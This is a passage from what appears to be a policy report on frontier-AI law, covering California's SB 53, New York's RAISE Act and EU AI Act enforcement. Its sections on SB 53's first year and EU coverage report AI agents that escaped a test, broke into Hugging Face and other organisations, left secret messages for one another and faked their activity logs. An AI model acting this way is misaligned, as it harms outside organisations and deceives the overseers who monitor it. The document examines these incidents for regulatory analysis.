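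### How unclear rules silence people

OpenAI says its policies were clear. The three researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing the relevant policies as it went. Both accounts could be partly right, because a rule can be clear about emailing a secret design to a competitor but unclear about answering an investigator's question.

Suppose METR asks an OpenAI engineer whether a set of records is complete, and she knows some are missing. If a written rule lets her discuss those records with METR, she can say so immediately. If she knows only that two colleagues who dealt with outside evaluators lost their jobs, she may refer the question to the legal department, and METR may wait weeks for an answer or never get one. Even a small risk of dismissal could deter her. If she has $3 million in unvested equity and thinks the conversation carries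 a 1% risk of losing it, her expected loss is $30,000, and she gains nothing personally by answering.

Nobody has retaliated against this engineer, so she has no claim to bring, and METR might never learn what it missed. OpenAI's staff could tell its evaluators less even if the company was entirely justified in dismissing all three researchers and wins every lawsuit.

OpenAI could reduce this fear, without conceding anything about the dismissals, by publishing rules that state what employees may tell an evaluator, which apps they may use and who can approve an exception. The rules would have to allow reports to the authorities, because SB 53 forbids policies that prevent covered employees from making them. Published rules would also make it easier for OpenAI to justify dismissing someone who broke them.

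## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the California law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, a year after vetoing a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) explains that the bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid causing or materially enabling such harms. They would also have had to be able to shut down any covered model they controlled, report safety incidents within 72 hours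 and hire an outside auditor every year.

Companies arguably owed much of this duty already under negligence law. The main change was in who could enforce it and when. The state attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for later ones.

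Three campaign groups sponsored SB 1047, and in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Elon Musk also supported the bill. Anthropic, which had won some amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the state's main business lobby, CalChamber, which said the bill would have stifled innovation. Mission Local reported that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

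In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's point about size is true, but it seems a weak reason to have no rule. SB 53 is open to the same criticism because it uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Dean Ball's objection to letting courts set the first standards is a better argument against SB 1047, since developers would have learned what reasonable care meant only when a court ruled on their conduct.

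### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify". The state would let developers design their own precautions, because they know most about their models, but would require them to disclose what they were doing and give outsiders ways to check. The experts recommended public transparency about safety practices, third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents to the government.

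Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to follow these recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that version would have required annual third-party audits, delayed until 2030 to let an auditing industry develop. It had already dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

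The bill became weaker still before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. The audits disappeared. An analysis by the California Legislature lists other late changes:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
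- A false or misleading statement no longer broke the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use went to the state in confidential summaries, and the public lost access to them.

Some of these changes are defensible. A company shouldn't pay a fine for an honest mistake about a technology it doesn't fully understand, and some secrecy is reasonable. But most of the changes weakened the "verify" half of the experts' formula. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". He signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

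### How SB 53 works

A company with $2 billion in annual revenue preparing to release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would exceed both of SB 53's thresholds. That would make it a large frontier developer with five main duties.

1. It must already have published a safety framework. This has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which results would lead it to act, what precautions it would then take, and how it protects its model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
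2. When it releases the model, it must post a transparency report on what the model is for and any restrictions on its use. Because the company is large, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.
3. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The statutory text on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also lets the company choose "another reasonable schedule".
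4. If it discovers a critical safety incident, it has 15 days to tell the same office. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
5. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.

A company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to the legislature's analysis, the penalties apply to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, but it doesn't face these penalties if it fails to do so.

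SB 53 specifies which subjects a company's framework must cover, but not how much risk is too much or which precautions are good enough. According to another analysis by the Assembly committee, the law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government. SB 53 therefore doesn't seem to cover the Pentagon's use of Gemini on classified networks, which Google employees petitioned against, as long as that use is lawful.

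### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, went further than SB 53. It forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for repeated violations.

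Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators then amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that technology companies lobbied hard, and that the resulting law went no further in substance than California's. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

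| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Annual outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
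| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company that discovers a reportable incident on 1 March 2027 will have until 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. Companies that operate in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline, so New York's law may speed up reporting everywhere. But the fines are small, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that people harmed by a violation can't sue under the RAISE Act.

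New York's more important addition may be its regulator. The Act creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurance companies, and gives the department broad power to make rules. If a developer's framework is too vague to enforce, the department might be able to demand more detail without a new law. Companies may well challenge the department, and how much it can demand will depend on how courts read the statute.

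Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three. Congress could override them, as the Trump administration has urged.

### SB 53's first year

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or escaping control, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

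The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. That seems right as good practice, but how the law would treat the ambiguity is a harder question. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but no court has yet decided whether to treat a safety framework the same way. Without such a rule, it is harder to prove that a company violated a loosely written framework.

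The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Nothing indicates that the complaint led to a lawsuit or a fine.

A more serious case arose in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a senior official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The state learned the details from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and from outside investigators the company had chosen to let in.

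KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains the gap by saying that developers must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. That is nearly right, but SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, one could argue that it wasn't designed to elicit deception and that OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test and that this didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. The state apparently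 agreed that no report was due, but the question seems closer than the official made it sound.

Wiener, who was running for Congress and had an interest in defending his bill, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because the bill's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. The state would have learned of it sooner from a report within 72 hours, and an auditor might or might not have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure.

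Newsom's office responded to such criticism by noting that the legislature designed SB 53 to be updated. The Office of Emergency Services added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That limit makes sense for incidents like stolen laptops, but less sense for AI agents that attack another business without being told to.

By August, OpenAI itself was calling for a stronger law, saying SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Nothing indicates that California had changed the law by early December.

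### What the attorney general has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). His main target then was Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot had made sexual images of people without their consent, a kind of harm SB 53 does not cover.

In August, California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes him as saying that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable".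 His public statements don't limit the inquiry to SB 53, so any case might rest mainly on other laws. A subpoena lets his office demand documents that SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to file.

There was no sign by early December 2026 that Bonta had sued or fined anyone under SB 53. There is also no public count of the incidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, aggregated summaries each year from January 2027. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

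### What a violation costs

A company deciding whether to skip a step in its framework would compare what it would gain with the fine it would expect to pay. Suppose running a safety test would delay a release by a month, and having the new model on sale would raise that month's revenue by 5%. If the attorney general has a one in ten chance of discovering the violation and winning the maximum fine, the expected fine is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000.

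The table applies these assumptions to the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large and to a hypothetical market leader with $24 billion in annual revenue.

| | Smallest large developer | Hypothetical market leader |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million | $24 billion |
| Revenue per month | $42 million | $2 billion |
| Extra revenue from releasing a month early | $2.1 million | $100 million |
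| Expected fine for one violation | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Violations needed for the expected fine to match the extra revenue | 21 | 1,000 |

The fine deters neither company. Even if the attorney general were certain to win, the leader's extra revenue would be 100 times the maximum fine. If only a fifth of that revenue were profit, the profit would still be 20 times the fine.

The result depends partly on how a court counts violations. Fortune reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how severe the violation was and how long it lasted. If each day of a month-long violation counted separately, the maximum would be about $30 million and the expected fine $3 million. The expected fine might deter the smaller company, but it is only 3% of what the leader gains.

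Restoring the original $10 million maximum wouldn't change the leader's decision either. SB 1047's fine of $50 million, for a model that took $500 million of computing power, would have come closer but still been too small, even if enforcement were certain. Shavell's reasoning about punitive damages, applied to fines, implies that with a one in ten chance of enforcement, the fine would have to reach $1 billion, about 4% of the leader's annual revenue, to cancel the gain.

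The one-in-ten chance is only an illustration. It would be much higher after a disaster, when investigators would examine everything the company had done, and much lower if nobody outside the company noticed a skipped test.

### Whether disclosure can work without large fines

Supporters of SB 53 could reply that this arithmetic leaves out most of what the law does. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law's purpose as generating evidence. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait, so it makes sense to find out first what developers do and what goes wrong. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case from a more sceptical view of regulation, praising the law for responding to demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to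 experiment.

Reputational damage can also cost a company far more than a fine. If a published violation drove away customers worth 1% of the hypothetical leader's annual revenue, the company would lose $240 million. Publicity has changed companies' behaviour before, as when Google gave up Project Maven. But customers will leave only if they notice the violation, care about it and have an alternative. If every leading developer has a vague framework, customers can't avoid the problem by switching.

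The documents may also help people who sue for negligence. A developer's framework might promise independent testing of a model's hacking ability. If the developer skipped the test and criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital couldn't sue under SB 53. But its lawyers could show the jury that the company had ignored a precaution it considered necessary. They would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack, which might be very difficult.

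This use of disclosure gives companies a reason to disclose less. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a law on disclosing training data and pay a small penalty rather than reveal facts that expose it to much greater liability. Developers have the same incentive with safety frameworks, but they usually don't need to break SB 53 to protect themselves. They can comply by publishing a framework as vague as most of those that Stelling and colleagues examined.

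The ban on false statements is harder to avoid, because a developer that says it tested a model when it didn't can't easily claim good faith. It might also face claims under consumer protection law, or under securities law if investors relied on the statement, and those could cost far more than $1 million. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to publish one procedure and follow another. Before the law, a company that ignored its own voluntary policy risked little more than embarrassment.

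KQED reported in July 2026 that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 doesn't forbid this, but a company that weakens its framework must publish and explain the change, which at least gives employees and journalists something to object to. Google withdrew its weapons pledge in much the same way.

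### Who checks the company's account

All these benefits depend on somebody discovering when a company's account is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that SB 53 provides no systematic way to discover this, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance.

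The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a company can control even when it lets outsiders investigate. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. OpenAI could set these limits because no law required an investigation. An auditor required by law would have had a stronger claim to see the records from May, although auditors whom a company chooses and pays may be reluctant to insist on seeing them.

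Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since finishing work on their report, one contributor has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the recommendations, but they show how small the pool of experts is. A state that wants to check what developers tell it will have to compete with those developers for these experts.

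## The European Union's AI Act and product liability rules

The European Union tried to plan regulation, whistleblower protection and compensation together, whereas California regulated frontier developers and protected some of their employees but left compensation to the courts. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for AI companies and extends EU whistleblower law to people who report breaches of them. In September 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, also published two draft directives on compensation for victims. It later withdrew one. The other was adopted, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

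### Duties for general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer in San Francisco can therefore avoid these duties only by keeping its models off the EU market.

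All these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The most advanced models carry extra duties because they may pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and the Commission can add others. Their developers must also:

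1. Test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological or nuclear incidents, and loss of control.
3. Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

The second duty goes further than SB 53 because a regulator can find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company did everything it promised.

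The Act doesn't specify how much testing or risk reduction is enough. Independent experts filled in some of the detail in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and usually let outside evaluators test it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while California normally allows 15.

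OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the Code's first list of signatories in August 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they comply.

The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and giving assurance that the system works. Developers must give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. This addresses a weakness, since most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined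 described no role for internal auditors. However, a chief executive can still overrule the people in all four jobs.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, notes in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets the Commission ask for access to source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. METR and Redwood Research had no comparable powers when they investigated the Hugging Face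 break-in.

Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before the powers began. The talks concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents AI developers in such matters, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. He says the AI Office had been very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a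 model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

The Commission's public tone became sharper in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

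In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had raised the same concern about OpenAI's models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nothing indicates that it has fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

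Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and staffing may limit how fast it can move. In 2025 the AI Office had a little over 125 employees, some of whom promote the use of AI rather than police developers, though it can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. In a letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the Commission to go beyond requests and use all its powers if necessary. They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Europe therefore shares some of California's difficulty in verifying what developers say, though its regulator has much stronger tools.

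### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so the Commission may lack the power to punish them. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes a test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which first reported the dispute. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

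The comparison supports regulating such tests, but it doesn't show that this Act covers them. The Commission may have a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If a company sells a model after it has escaped a test, the Commission could ask whether the company dealt properly with what the escape revealed. A court wouldn't have to treat the escape itself as a product launch. People familiar with the planned investigations made a bolder claim to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

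The argument from Article 55 wouldn't help if the company never sold the model. If the companies won in Europe, the AI Act would leave a gap in its coverage of internal use, where the most capable systems are likely to appear first. California's SB 53 is much weaker overall, but it explicitly requires large developers to report on risks from internal use.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. The company may have done so only as a precaution, so the notification isn't an admission that the Act applied. But the EU received a report of an event that a California official said fell below that state's threshold. The panel of experts still warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

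### What the maximum fine would cost OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, so a 3% fine would be about $390 million. The table uses the same assumptions as earlier for SB 53: releasing a model a month early adds 5% to that month's revenue, and the company has a one in ten chance of paying the maximum fine.

| | SB 53, one violation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $390 million |
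| Expected fine | $0.1 million | $39 million |
| Extra revenue from early release | $54 million | $54 million |
| Extra profit, if a fifth of revenue is profit | $11 million | $11 million |

The expected European fine is smaller than the extra revenue but more than three times the extra profit. It could therefore deter a company that cares about profit, but might not deter one that is losing money to win market share. The same comparison holds for any developer with more than €500 million in turnover, because the fine rises with turnover, unlike the fine under SB 53.

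These figures assume the maximum fine, which the Commission is unlikely to impose for a first offence. It has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

Losing access to the European market could cost a developer more than a fine. If European customers brought in a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, a three-month ban would cost the company $650 million, well above the maximum fine. But a ban would also take the product away from every European business that relies on it, so the Commission has good reason to reserve bans for extreme cases.

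The Commission also has to consider how the American government will react. It fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, and President Trump then threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. The fine shows that the Commission will punish a large American company. But European exporters who have nothing to do with AI would bear part of the cost of a tariff, and their governments may press the Commission to be lenient with the next developer.

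### Competitiveness and the digital omnibus

European companies have lobbied against the Act too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping and would make Europe less competitive. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed amendments that would grant part of the request.

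The amendments, known as the digital omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They postponed most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the technical standards companies need to follow were not ready. The omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in using AI, and gave some existing systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content.

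But it didn't postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. It extended the Office's supervision to some products that developers build on their own models, and it banned AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Frontier developers therefore gained less from the delay than businesses that use AI to screen job applicants or diagnose patients.

The complaint about cost is more persuasive for small companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but 5% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. The computing threshold exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties, though it could still discourage a European company from training a larger model.

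Developers can also delay a European release or leave out features. European firms would then have older models than their American competitors, which could cost the economy far more than the paperwork. In the letter that Uuk describes, supporters of strict enforcement reply that it would benefit European companies. That is plausible for the many firms that buy models from others and can't test them properly. It is less obviously true for Mistral, which has to comply with the rules itself while competing with other developers.

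### Whistleblowers in Europe and California

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. Since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. The Directive covers current and former employees, contractors, unpaid trainees and job applicants. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, a court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it acted for another reason. Whistleblowers cannot waive these rights by contract.

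Unlike any of the American laws discussed above, the Directive also protects some people who go to the press. A whistleblower normally has to report to an authority first and give it three months to act, or six in some cases, but can go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. This gives AI employees much of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, while protecting trade secrets from people who skip the official channels without good reason.

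The employee's report must still concern a breach of the law, not merely a danger. But this distinction matters less under the AI Act, because a developer that fails to address a serious systemic risk may be breaking the law.

The AI Office has an online Whistleblower Tool through which people who work with AI developers can securely report possible violations. The European Commission promises to keep the information confidential. A researcher in California can use the tool, but it protects her only by keeping her identity secret. If her employer identifies her and retaliates, she will probably have to seek a remedy in an American court.

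Suppose two OpenAI researchers, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, report the same unaddressed risk to the AI Office, and the company fires both. The Dublin researcher can rely on the Irish law that implements the Directive. The San Francisco researcher probably can't, because she works in California for an American employer. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code won't clearly help her either, since it protects reports of breaches of federal, state or local rules, and the AI Act is none of these. She would be safer if she also told California's attorney general about any breach of SB 53.

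Google DeepMind's London researchers are also outside the EU, but British whistleblower law covers reports of foreign-law breaches. It would protect them if they reported a breach to their employer, though they would have to meet stricter conditions for protection if they went straight to the AI Office.

The Code of Practice may help the researcher in San Francisco indirectly. One example of good practice in its section on healthy risk culture is not retaliating against workers who inform authorities about systemic risks, and this isn't limited to workers in Europe. She couldn't sue under the Code, but the AI Office could ask why a signatory had dismissed her. The example would be much harder to apply to Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is not an authority.

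### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, and the Commission's two liability proposals were meant to fill that gap. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued for negligence under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output. The victim would still have had to show that the output caused the injury.

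In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Member states had shown little enthusiasm for it, and industry argued that the new product liability rules were enough. The announcement came during a wider effort to cut regulation and amid strong American criticism of European technology law. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to industry. Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the reason.

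### The new Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software. A victim has to show only that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the harm. Developers remain responsible for defects that appear after release if they control the updates. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

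The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in normal use, and Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for American negligence law. The same presumption can apply when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A breach of the AI Act might therefore help a victim win damages, although courts will have to decide which of the Act's duties count as product safety rules.

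If one company builds an agent on another's model, a victim may be able to sue both, which would make cases like Manus less confusing. A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't strengthen this defence by declining to look for dangers.

The Directive covers a narrower set of harms than these rules might suggest.

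| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A defective chatbot causes a user's death or a medically recognised mental illness | Yes | Covers death and injury, including psychological injury |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes | Covers the loss of private data |
| An AI agent deletes a company's customer records | No | Only individuals can claim |
| A hiring tool rejects someone because of her race | No | Excludes discrimination |
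| Bad financial advice costs someone her savings | No | Excludes purely financial loss |

Hugging Face couldn't have used the Product Liability Directive against OpenAI, because companies can't claim under it. It would have to sue under national law, where the AI Liability Directive might have made it easier to link fault to the damage. A patient injured when a cyberattack shut down a hospital could in principle claim under the Product Liability Directive, but she would have to identify the model and show that a defect in it caused the attack. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cap damages or require developers to carry insurance, so victims could still go uncompensated if the company can't pay.

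The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which didn't make clear whether software counted as a product. A major update to an existing model could bring it under the new rules.

Victims will also depend on their governments to put the Directive into national law by the deadline. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but it is unclear how many of the 27 member states will have a law in force in time. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but a victim can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company. The victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but this would cost the developer nothing.

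## The 2026 employee petition and the stalled federal law

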